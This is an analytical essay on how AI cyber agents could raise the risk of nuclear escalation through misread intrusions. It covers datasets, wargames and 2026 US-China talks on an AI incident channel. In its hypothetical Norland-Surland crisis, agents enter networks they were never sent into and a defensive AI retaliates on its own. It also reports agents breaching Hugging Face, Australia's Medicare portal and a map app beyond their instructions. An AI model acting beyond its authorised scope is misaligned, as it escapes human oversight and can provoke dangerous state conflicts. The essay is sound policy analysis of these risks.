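If the leaders think a disarming strike may be coming, they face what strategists call use-or-lose pressure, because the longer they wait, the fewer weapons they expect to have left. They could send mobile missiles out of their bases, put bombers on alert, or threaten nuclear war. In the worst case they could use a few nuclear weapons, most likely to frighten the rival into stopping. The first two steps protect the weapons but look from outside like preparations to use them. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, but American officials who doubt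 the pledge might see its missiles leaving their bases and expect an attack.

This could happen even if the rival had not planned a disarming strike, or was incapable of one. Acton argues that a government might not notice a sophisticated attack until an order to launch failed. A government that believes this, and thinks its rival's hackers are very good, could conclude that it is under attack without any evidence.

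The United States is less worried about losing its nuclear weapons, so it is more likely to mistake a non-nuclear attack for preparation for nuclear war, which Acton and colleagues call "misinterpreted warning". Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* quotes Acton's example of Russia attacking American early-warning satellites so that its non-nuclear missiles can get through defences in Europe. To Americans, he says, it would look as if Russia were preparing for nuclear war. American leaders might also worry that they were losing the sensors they would need to find and destroy Russian missiles later, and decide to act while the sensors still worked. In 2018 the US government threatened that it might respond with nuclear weapons to non-nuclear attacks on these systems. Acton thought the threat disproportionate and likely to be dismissed as bluster.

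A third country could set off the same fears. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear networks, so during a crisis with one of them, the Americans might find code planted by another. In the Solar Sunrise case, the White House official Richard Clarke and his colleagues at first assumed that Iraq was responsible.

Fear of hacking can also make nuclear weapons less safe in peacetime. Acton worries that a government might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, for fear that a hacker could use them to block an authorised launch. Or it might let junior officers launch if they lost contact with headquarters, and then an ordinary communications failure could be catastrophic.

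Acton argues that known systems, plans and fears could combine to cause unintended escalation, but no publicly known crisis has followed the whole path he describes. Officials in China and Russia generally do not regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. Acton and colleagues think this attitude makes such escalation more likely, because leaders who don't expect misunderstandings do less to prevent them and are quicker to assume the worst when something ambiguous happens.

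### How much time each kind of target leaves

States could use highly autonomous cyber agents against civilian systems, critical infrastructure, or military systems connected to nuclear forces. The risk of nuclear escalation depends most on how long the victim can safely take to respond.

An attack on banks or hospitals might kill people and do enormous economic damage, but it would leave the victim's nuclear forces intact. Leaders would probably have time to find out what had happened and talk to the other side.

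A cyberattack on ports or a power grid could do as much harm as bombing, but a state that launched one would probably already be prepared for war. Russian hackers disabled the Viasat satellite network as Russia invaded Ukraine, an invasion that was going ahead anyway. AI agents could make such an attack more destructive without being the reason for the war.

That reasoning applies to a state that intends to cause a blackout, but not to the intruder at the power company, who may only be spying, or to an AI agent that reaches the circuit breakers without orders. Either could cause a serious confrontation between governments that had not prepared for one. Even then, a blackout would not usually threaten the victim's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so its leaders could still take time to investigate.

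A government may not feel able to wait if the intruder is in a military system connected to nuclear forces. A Russian land-based missile would take about 25 minutes to reach the United States, and in that time Americans would have to detect it, work out what it was aimed at and decide what to do. A government that expects so little time after a launch has a strong reason to act on earlier signs of an attack, and an intrusion into its warning system during a crisis might look like one.

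Just Security does not expect AI agents to change the restraint that has usually kept hacking between states from escalating, since leaders will still not want a war. It expects more frequent and damaging attacks on military systems, with tools whose failures people understand less well, and warns that the speed of those tools could make a mistake harder to contain. But it credits past restraint partly to the people who ran the operations and could pause or abort them. If that is right, handing operations to agents removes some of the restraint even if leaders remain cautious.

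The number of operations matters as well. Let *q* be the chance that one intrusion into a nuclear-related system causes a dangerous misreading, and *n* the number of such intrusions in a year. If they are independent, the chance of at least one misreading is:

*1 − (1 − q)^n*

If *q* is one in a thousand, an invented figure, five intrusions a year give a chance of 0.5 per cent, and 100 give 9.5 per cent. But *q* might fall as officials got used to these intrusions. At one in ten thousand, 100 intrusions would give a chance of only 1 per cent. More intrusions increase the danger unless governments' ability to interpret them improves at the same pace, and a crisis could undo much of what governments had learned.

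One objection is that hackers can't do much to nuclear systems that are old and barely connected to anything. For this reason, senior American commanders have called the cyber threat to their present systems fairly minimal. Acton cites three Russian experts, one of them a former general in the missile forces, who say that Russia's nuclear command systems are isolated and probably not vulnerable. They think the radio links to satellites are more exposed. Another Russian scholar, Sergey Rogov, has said that cyber weapons are probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces.

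Old equipment isn't always safe. In the 1990s, a faulty firewall could reportedly have let outsiders send launch orders to American submarines in the Atlantic. The old equipment is also being replaced, because commanders want systems that share data quickly and work with conventional forces. These new systems have more software and more connections for hackers to exploit.

Nuclear systems are replaced slowly, which partly supports both sides of this argument. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late this century. Many of the old, isolated systems will therefore stay in use for years. But engineers are also finalizing the designs of new systems that will have to withstand decades of improvement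 in AI.

The objection is strongest for the equipment that launches the weapons. It is much weaker for the systems Acton worries about most, warning satellites and communications networks, because they have to connect to conventional forces to do their other jobs.

### A fictional crisis, hour by hour

Norland and Surland are imaginary countries with nuclear weapons, and both claim the same island. Surland's leaders want to know whether Norland's fleet is about to sail, but they have no plans to attack. In the first version of the crisis, people do the hacking.

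| Hour | What happens | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Surland's leaders ask their hackers to find out about the fleet. | The hackers already have access to a company that services Norland's military satellite station. |
| 36 | The hackers enter the station and start copying naval orders. | They don't know that the station also carries nuclear orders. |
| 48 | Norland's engineers notice a strange login. | Detection takes 12 hours. |
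| 54 | The station's satellite link fails for ten minutes. | The cause is a bad power supply. |
| 60 | Norland's leaders meet. | They need six hours to gather and get a briefing. |
| 72 | The engineers report that the intruder only copied messages and that the power supply caused the failure. | The investigation takes 24 hours from detection. |

The danger lies between hours 60 and 72. Norland's leaders know that somebody is inside a station that carries nuclear orders and that its link has failed, but they don't know whether the two are connected. If they wait, they get a reassuring answer 12 hours later and the affair ends in a protest. If they send their mobile missiles out of their bases, Surland will see the missiles moving without knowing that its own search for information about ships was the cause.

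In the second version, Surland uses AI agents, and Norland uses AI to defend itself.

| Hour | What happens | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Surland's leaders ask the same question, and their hackers give the job to agents. | The agents start with the same access. |
| 3 | The agents enter the station. They also use passwords they find there to enter four other military networks, one of which handles early-warning data. | Nobody told the agents to stay out of other networks. |
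| 4 | Norland's defensive AI detects all five intrusions. | Detection takes one hour. |
| 5 | The link fails for ten minutes. The defensive AI then disconnects the station from outside networks. | The power supply is just as bad, and the AI has permission to disconnect the station. |
| 11 | Norland's leaders meet. | They still need six hours. |
| 20 | The engineers report that the agents only copied data and that the power supply caused the failure. | With AI, checking all five networks takes 16 hours from detection. |

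Norland's leaders now wait nine hours for an answer instead of 12, so AI has shortened the most dangerous period. But the news at the meeting is worse, because they learn that somebody has entered five military networks within about an hour, including one for early warning, and that the station is now offline. They also hear this two days sooner, when diplomats have had less time to work on the dispute over the island.

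Surland's leaders asked only about ships, so they may not know that the agents are in Norland's early-warning network. If Norland's leaders call to ask about the intrusion and Surland's leaders deny it, they will seem to be lying even though they believe what they are saying.

In this crisis, the agents do most of their harm by entering networks nobody sent them into. If they had stayed in the satellite station, and checking one network took nine hours, the engineers would have had the answer at hour 13. Norland's leaders would have waited two hours, far less than in the version with human hackers. Fast hacking alone therefore doesn't make this crisis more dangerous, as long as the defenders are also fast.

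AI doesn't affect the power supply, what the station carries, the six hours the leaders need or their fear of losing their missiles. If the station handled only naval orders and the agents stayed inside it, both versions would probably end as an ordinary spying scandal.

The story would change most if Norland's defensive AI had permission to strike back. Suppose it attacks Surland's military computers at hour 4, Surland's own software responds, and one side or the other acts every ten minutes. By the time Norland's leaders meet at hour 11, the two systems will have acted 42 times between them. Some of Surland's supply ships may be stuck in port, and Surland may think Norland has started the war for the island. Norland's leaders would then have to decide whether to stop a fight that neither government had ordered, rather than how to respond to an intrusion, and they would not know whether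 Surland's software would stop too.

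## What the record and experiments show about cyber escalation

No publicly known war has begun the way one might between Norland and Surland. States have been breaking into one another's computers for decades, and some intruders have cut off electricity or wrecked centrifuges. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue that hacking is becoming more dangerous, but even they accept that no state has responded to another state's hacking with armed force. This is the sceptics' best argument, because anyone who predicts escalation has to explain why it hasn't happened.

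### What rivals do after a hack

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness have spent years counting cyber operations between rival states. Each entry in their dataset is a whole operation, which may include thousands of intrusions. Researchers use news stories and technical reports to record who attacked whom, what the attacker wanted and how much harm the operation did. They rely on public attributions to identify the attacker, and they leave out purely criminal hacking. They score severity from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for mass death.

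The second version of the dataset described in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* covers 433 incidents between 2000 and 2020. Spying accounts for 61 per cent and simple disruption, such as flooding a website with traffic, for 28 per cent. Only about 11 per cent did more serious damage to the target's systems, and no incident scored above 6 for severity.

Valeriano and Jensen used an earlier version to find out what happened next. Their 2019 study, *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, came from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint. It covers 272 operations between 2000 and 2016 and concludes that a response is rarely more severe than the original operation. Regrouping the study's figures gives a less tidy picture:

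| Severity of the operation | Operations | No cyber response within a year | Milder response | Equally severe response | More severe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 95 | 59 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 101 | 79 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 52 | 30 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **272** | **184** | **19** | **39** | **30** |

Two-thirds of the operations drew no cyber response. But 30 of the 88 responses (the study's text says 89), about a third, were more severe than the operation before them. That is not rare, although 17 of the 30 were only one point higher in severity.

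The method probably inflates that number. It counts the victim's most severe cyber response within a year, but rivals that hack each other constantly would have carried out some of those operations anyway. Valeriano and Maness's earlier *Avoiding Escalation in Cyberspace* found only 17 cyber responses, two of them more severe than the original incident, and no response of any kind to 78 per cent of incidents.

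The results at the top of the scale are more reassuring. Six of the 15 operations that scored 5 or 6 drew a cyber response from the victim, and each response was milder than the original operation. Even among operations meant to degrade or destroy the target's systems, about half drew no cyber response.

The dataset leaves out whatever both governments kept secret, so it must undercount retaliation by hacking. It is more reliable on military retaliation, which matters most here, because a government can't easily bomb a rival in secret.

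Escalation appears more common when it is defined more broadly. In *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation*, Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath (2026) examined 54 well-documented campaigns from 2007 to 2025 and labelled 33 of them escalatory. They judged each campaign by its impact, its ties to a state, its connection to a crisis and how long it lasted. Two coders working independently almost always agreed. By this standard a campaign can be escalatory even if the victim doesn't respond, so the result doesn't contradict the sceptics, who are asking whether hacking leads to force. It is better evidence of states' willingness to carry out harmful, persistent hacking than of any link between hacking and force.

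### Why hacking seldom leads to force

Erica and Shawn Lonergan explain this restraint in their book *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, which argues that hacking is less dangerous than people usually assume, according to Columbia University's *Book Talk* (2023). The argument grew out of a 2019 article, published under the names Borghard and Lonergan, in which they gave four reasons.

A state that wants to hit back may lack the access to do it. Getting into an important system takes a long time, so when a crisis begins, leaders can use only the access they already have. Defenders close routes as they discover them, which leaves both sides with fewer options after each exchange. While the two sides look for new routes, tempers can cool and diplomats can talk.

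Cyber attacks can also do only limited damage compared with conventional weapons. Hurricane Sandy cut off power to more than 8.5 million Americans in 2012, some of them for weeks, and the outages killed about 50 people. A cyber attack with the same effect would be a disaster, but even a limited bombing campaign could kill far more people.

Leaders also risk losing intelligence when they attack. An operation that causes a blackout alerts the victim to an intruder in its network, and the attacker may lose a source that took years to build.

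Finally, a military response looks out of proportion when a hack has killed nobody. The article found only two cases in which a government had used force against hackers. The United States killed members of Islamic State with drones in 2015, and Israel bombed Hamas hackers in 2019. Neither group could do much to escalate in return.

The Lonergans acknowledge an important exception, which they expect to be rare. When the stakes are high, a leader who is determined to escalate may turn to missiles for lack of a good cyber option.

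NotPetya, the Russian malware that spread around the world from Ukraine in June 2017, tested governments' restraint more severely than any earlier cyberattack. It cost about 10 billion dollars, including some 300 million each for the shipping company Maersk and for FedEx. No government treated it as an act of war. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia's military the following February, and the United States later imposed sanctions and brought criminal charges.

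The case is strong evidence that even enormous financial loss doesn't lead to military retaliation on its own. It is a poorer guide to what the minister would do about the power company. Most of the foreign victims were bystanders, and nobody is known to have died. The attack was over by the time governments named Russia, and no NATO government had to decide within hours whether something worse was coming. Ukraine, the intended target, was already fighting Russian-backed forces.

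### What people choose in surveys and wargames

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider ran a survey experiment in which members of the American public judged hypothetical attacks that did the same damage by different means. For example, a power plant might be destroyed by hackers in one version and by bombs in another. People saw the cyber attack as less severe and were considerably more reluctant to retaliate with force. Kreps and Schneider call this a firebreak, a gap that keeps a conflict from spreading from one kind of weapon to another.

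The gap may not be wide enough for the worst attacks. Atherton's *Ladder Theory Part II* describes another survey in which the public preferred to respond to hacking with hacking, but wanted harsher responses to more severe attacks.

These surveys are good evidence that voters wouldn't pressure a reluctant president into a war over a cyberattack. They are much weaker evidence of how presidents would act, because presidents would have secret intelligence, worried generals and perhaps very little time. The people in the experiment also knew that an attack had happened and what it had destroyed, whereas the minister knows only that somebody is inside the power company's network.

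Healey and Jervis draw the opposite lesson from the same result. A rival that believes Americans won't take a cyber attack very seriously may be more tempted to try one, so a firebreak helps only if attackers don't rely on it too heavily.

Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, concluded from simulations and surveys that cyber operations offer leaders an "escalatory offramp", a way to avoid a fight. When participants responding to a military crisis could choose from a wide range of tools, they more often than not chose cyber options to calm it.

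Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer tested a more dangerous situation in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). In their wargame, 580 players acted as leaders of an imaginary nuclear-armed state in a crisis with another. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could attack the rival's nuclear command system, some learned that their own system had a weakness the rival might exploit, and others had both or neither.

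The researchers found that the teams with vulnerable systems had no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons, despite widespread concern about use-or-lose pressure. The teams with the cyber weapon posed the bigger danger, because confidence in it encouraged more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Vulnerability did encourage some teams to automate their nuclear forces or let subordinates launch without further orders, much as Acton feared.

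The game is better evidence than a survey because players had to argue with one another and deal with the consequences of their decisions for a few hours. But they faced no real danger, and the organisers told them about the weaknesses. In a real crisis, leaders might see only an unexplained login and have to guess its purpose. The game therefore tested how people behave when they know they are vulnerable, without the difficulty of telling spying from attack.

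Its result about confidence is more relevant to AI. If a government's AI agents have entered a dozen of a rival's military networks in a week, the government may believe it can disable the rival's missiles. That belief could be wrong, because getting into a network doesn't prove that an attack from inside it will work.

### Calm times and crises

Healey and Jervis think sceptics and pessimists are describing different situations. In calm times, hacking relieves pressure because a leader who has to respond to a provocation can order a cyber operation that kills nobody and does only repairable damage.

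Their best example is from June 2019, after Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone. President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute because they might have killed about 150 people, but he let the military disrupt Iranian computer systems. Iran didn't respond with violence. According to American and allied officials, its supreme leader had also blocked any large direct retaliation and allowed only cyber operations. Both governments wanted to avoid a war, and hacking let them act without starting one.

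Healey and Jervis expect the same qualities to have the opposite effect in a serious crisis, a reversal they call the escalation inversion. A leader who would never order a missile strike may try a cyber attack because it seems mild and reversible. Jim Miller, formerly the third-ranking official at the Pentagon, told them that the incentives to start a war with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space are "enormous". Healey and Jervis compare these incentives with the mobilisation timetables of 1914, when each army feared it would lose if it mobilised second.

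The Lonergans and their critics agree that access is fragile, but they disagree about how this affects leaders' decisions. A leader who can use a route into a rival's air defences only once has good reason to save it for a more important occasion. If war seems likely next week, the leader has reason to use the route now, because the rival may find and close it before the war starts. Fragile access can therefore explain both decades of restraint and a sudden attack.

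Some simple statistics show why a peaceful record can't settle this. Suppose *n* incidents have happened and none has led to force. If they are independent, the highest risk per incident that still gives the clean record at least a 5 per cent chance is:

*1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)*

For the 433 incidents in the dataset, the limit is a reassuring 0.7 per cent. But suppose, for illustration, that defenders discovered only five of them during a grave crisis between nuclear powers (the true number may be zero). The limit for those five would be 45 per cent, so we could learn almost nothing from the record about such a crisis. Healey and Jervis make the related point that hacking between the major powers developed in fairly peaceful times, so those conditions, rather than hacking itself, may explain the restraint.

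This weakens the sceptical case without proving the inversion, which Healey and Jervis support with theory and officials' opinions but no clear historical example. They also argue that hacking has been intensifying and could start a crisis by itself. They note that the American military's central cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to at least 6,200 twenty years later, while incidents became more serious. Some of that growth reflects how much more of the world runs on computers, but they argue that this isn't the full explanation. Spies had stolen campaign emails before 2016, for example, but that year Russia published them to influence an election. Russia took a bigger risk with an old technique, though even then the United States didn't respond with force.

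### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

In early 2026 the United States used hacking alongside military force in Venezuela and Iran. Just Security cites both operations as evidence that hacking is an increasingly important "adjunct" to physical attacks. It also mentions a military cyber operation that helped set the conditions for strikes.

American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in January. President Trump suggested afterwards that American expertise had turned off most of the lights in Caracas, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, named Cyber Command among the organisations that had cleared the way for the operation's aircraft. Neither explained what the hackers had done, so it remains unclear how much of the blackout they caused.

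Neither case is good evidence that hacking drives escalation. Hackers who clear a path for aircraft are carrying out an earlier decision to use force. The war in Ukraine followed a similar sequence on a larger scale. Researchers at the University of Maryland, who recorded 13,327 cyber events between 2014 and 2023, found that disruptive attacks rose sharply after Russia's invasion in 2022 and returned to their usual level the next year. Lonergan (2022), in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy*, was not surprised that cyberattacks played a negligible role in that war.

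In 2019 Trump used hacking against Iran in place of air strikes, but in 2026 the United States used it against Iran to support a military campaign. The countries and the president were the same, but Trump had become more willing to use force. This supports Healey and Jervis's view that the situation matters more than the technology.

The two operations should also make defenders more suspicious. An engineer in Caracas who found American hackers in a local network in December might reasonably have called it spying, and might have been wrong. Other governments that find American hackers in their networks while American ships are offshore would now start with a higher estimate of the chance of an attack.

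### Which causes of restraint AI leaves in place

So far, responses to cyber intrusions have remained restrained since AI agents came into use. In 2026, Taiwan, Australia and the European Commission responded to intrusions involving AI with alerts, complaints and repairs. But none of those intrusions happened during a major military crisis, and neither the Kreps and Schneider survey nor the nuclear wargame tested how people respond to intrusions by AI agents. We therefore need to ask what kept past conflicts limited and whether AI changes it.

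**Skilled hackers were scarce.** Russia's hacking became noticeably cruder within weeks of its invasion of Ukraine as it used up its initial technical resources, according to research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment described in Just Security. AI agents that can keep finding new ways into systems would remove much of this limit.

More incidents raise the overall risk of escalation even if each one is as safe as before. The dataset's 433 incidents come to about 21 a year. At the highest risk consistent with the clean record, 0.7 per cent per incident, that would mean one military response about every seven years. If AI raised the number of incidents to 200 a year, it would mean more than one military response a year. The true risk is probably far lower, but the past record is not enough to establish that 200 incidents a year would be safe.

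**Preparation was slow.** States had long pauses while they looked for new access, which gave diplomats time to work. AI has made it much faster to get into a network, so those pauses may disappear. But faster preparation could also make the Lonergans' exception less dangerous. A leader who needs a response this week and has no access to the right targets may have to choose between missiles and doing nothing. If AI agents can provide a harmless but visible cyber option in two days, that leader has the choice Trump had in 2019. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the leader wants to avoid escalation.

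**States held back because they didn't want to lose their access.** This restraint weakens if AI agents can easily replace a lost foothold. It should last longest for the hardest targets, such as networks with no connection to the internet, where gaining access may still require a human spy. Losing those networks would also frighten a rival most.

**The damage was limited, and mostly still is.** Campaigns run by AI agents have mainly copied data, and wrecking a particular machine still takes engineering that agents haven't been shown to do reliably. If an AI-run attack killed hundreds of people, NotPetya and the surveys would be a poor guide to the response, because the record contains no comparable attack.

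**People controlled the operations.** Just Security's point that human operators could pause or abort an operation applies less to agents that act faster than anyone can supervise. People can also keep following a routine after it has become dangerous. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American naval commanders followed approved procedure and used depth charges to keep down Soviet submarines that had nuclear weapons on board. An agent might likewise keep following instructions written in a calm period during a crisis, unless somebody remembered to change them. People can tell an agent in advance to stop when tension rises, and an agent that follows instructions might do so more reliably than a scattered group of hackers, but the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal is a reason not to count on this.

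**Leaders did not want to risk war over a hack.** This is probably the strongest of these restraints, and AI does not change it. A government that finds AI agents in its power company's systems in peacetime will still have good reason to remove them and complain rather than risk war. The past record should therefore be a good guide to what leaders deliberately choose in peacetime. In a crisis, leaders who think war is coming anyway may compare attacking with letting the other side attack first, rather than with peace.

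## Crisis channels and agreed limits

A leader who thinks war is coming anyway may still hold off if the rival calls with a good reason to wait. Governments set up crisis lines so that such a call reaches the right person quickly. The best known is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between the two governments.

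### What a crisis line can do

A government can use a crisis line to report something the other side may not have noticed, ask about something it has found, deny responsibility, or explain what it is doing. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft to investigate and used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders why the aircraft were flying. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow could compare his explanation with what the aircraft did.

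Hackers are much harder to watch. If the minister asks the rival about the intruder at the power company, the rival will almost certainly deny involvement. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival's leaders didn't order the intrusion. Leaders who didn't order it will always deny it, and leaders who did will deny it, say, 95 per cent of the time. Of 100 such intrusions, the minister would hear 20 honest denials and 76 false ones, so a denial raises the minister's estimate only to 21 per cent.

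A report that arrives before the engineers have found anything is much stronger evidence that the government didn't order the intrusion, because reporting it means giving up the access. Suppose governments report half of the intrusions they didn't order and 2 per cent of those they did. Of the same 100 intrusions, 20 unordered and 80 ordered, 10 would lead to honest reports and 1.6 to dishonest ones, so the minister could be 86 per cent sure that nobody in charge had ordered a reported intrusion. But spies could learn to report themselves when they are about to be caught. If governments reported 20 per cent of the intrusions they had ordered, the minister's confidence would fall to 38 per cent.

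Asking a rival about an intrusion can help even if the rival lies in reply. The rival learns that the engineers have found the intruder and that the minister is worried, and it can then order its hackers away from the circuit breakers without admitting anything. But asking also reveals what the defenders know, so the hackers may hide better or speed up.

### Lines that went quiet

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed that their governments would send urgent questions about cyber incidents through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already exchanged notices of missile tests. They also set up a direct telephone line between a White House official and a senior member of Russia's Security Council.

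The Obama administration used the nuclear centres' link on 31 October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election eight days later. According to American press accounts, Moscow confirmed receipt the next day and sent a denial after the election. The two governments had set up the link to clear up misunderstandings, but in 2016 they probably understood each other quite well. We don't know whether the warning stopped anything, because Russia may not have planned further interference.

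Obama's successors were no more successful. Joe Biden and Putin began regular talks between cyber experts in 2021, but these ended after Russia invaded Ukraine. In April 2022 a Russian Security Council official said Washington had closed the channel. It is unclear whether he also meant the lines set up in 2013, and there is no public sign that either side still uses them to discuss hacking.

China has repeatedly cut off military contact with the United States to show its displeasure. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* describes how Beijing suspended the military hotline in August 2022, after the US House speaker visited Taiwan. While the hotline was suspended, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore the hotline, but they made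 little use of it. Their defence ministers agreed again in October 2025 to set up military channels.

The United States and China disagree about what a crisis line is for. American officials tend to see it as a safety device that should work however bad relations are. Chinese strategists have argued that it encourages the Americans to take more risks near China's coast. The same objection would apply to hacking, since a government may be more willing to attempt an intrusion if it expects to be able to explain it away.

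The two navies have done better. Since 1998 they have met under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement to discuss dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft. China cancelled these meetings too in 2022, but they have since resumed. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers met from 18 to 20 November to review how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters.

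Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend these naval talks as a model for AI. They argue that the two governments can sustain such talks when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. The naval talks are a useful model for meeting regularly, but they fit less well when the two sides need to compare evidence. After two ships nearly collide, both crews have radar tracks and video of the event. After a cyber intrusion, only one side may know that it happened, and even if both know, only the intruder may know why.

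### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Official talks on AI between the United States and China began in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not survive the change of American president, mainly because of how Washington had staffed it. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks on AI.

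The subject came up again at President Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman made a broader announcement on 19 May, saying the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between the two governments. Neither statement dealt with intrusions by the governments' own agents.

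Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Bessent would lead the American side in talks before Xi's visit to Washington. During that visit, from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed on an incident channel, a line through which they can warn or question each other about a specific event. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, point out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government instead published its own list of results. The Chinese wording below comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and the American wording from the White House fact sheet as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

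| | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication | To be concluded "as soon as possible" | Not mentioned |

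The difference between "AI" and "SI" is probably a matter of taste. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. But an official who didn't want to report an intrusion could later argue that the cheap, freely available model used in it was not superintelligent.

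The missing memorandum matters more, because the armed forces carry out many of the intrusions that could frighten a rival. Officers from the two militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which summarises the American statement, says they discussed "additional channels to promote effective crisis management". The Chinese spokesman said they discussed avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Global Times. Neither side mentioned hacking or announced that it had signed the memorandum.

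Bessent gave the fullest description of the AI channel in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and use the channel to alert each other directly to serious incidents, though he did not say what would count as serious.

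Officials had hoped to settle such details when Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. In China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI that "always remains under human control". The account also announces an action plan for the overall relationship but doesn't mention the incident channel. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails and hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant.

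The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account includes only Xi's general remark about human control, so it is unclear whether the Chinese government thinks it made the same promise.

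None of these statements gives an opening date for the channel or indicates whether the two governments held the dialogue exchange they had scheduled for November. The leaders' next chance to settle this is the G20 summit in Miami in December. The American state broadcaster VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

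### What the incident channel would need

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how the channel would work if an AI agent got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, much as OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal. He thought it unclear "how Beijing or Washington would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

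The two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident before either could report one. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, suggested that reporting should start earlier, when an autonomous agent enters a computer system in either country without permission.

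Chan's version would keep the number of calls down, but it would leave out the intruder at the power company, who has broken nothing. Triolo's would include that intruder, along with a great many criminals and spies, and no government is going to report its own spying. A workable rule might require a report when three things are true:

1. An AI agent run from one country has entered a system in the other.
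2. The government of the first country didn't order it to.
3. The system belongs to an agreed category, such as power, water, hospitals or military communications.

If China reliably reported accidents under this rule, American officials would conclude that any Chinese intrusion it hadn't reported was deliberate. Both governments benefit from some doubt about which intrusions they ordered, so both have a reason to keep the definition vague.

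A government also can't report what its companies haven't told it. Australia learned of the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened, and most of the delay was at OpenAI. Triolo told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The European Union requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025).

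Companies have reasons not to report incidents. AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) quotes Chan saying that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". In October, outside investigators reported a fleet of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent that were seeking information from a map app. Tencent then acknowledged that some agents had browsed in ways it hadn't intended during tests of other companies' models. A company will be even less willing to report an incident if its government might pass the details to a rival. Lighter penalties for companies that report early would help, but governments would have to keep that promise even during a public scandal.

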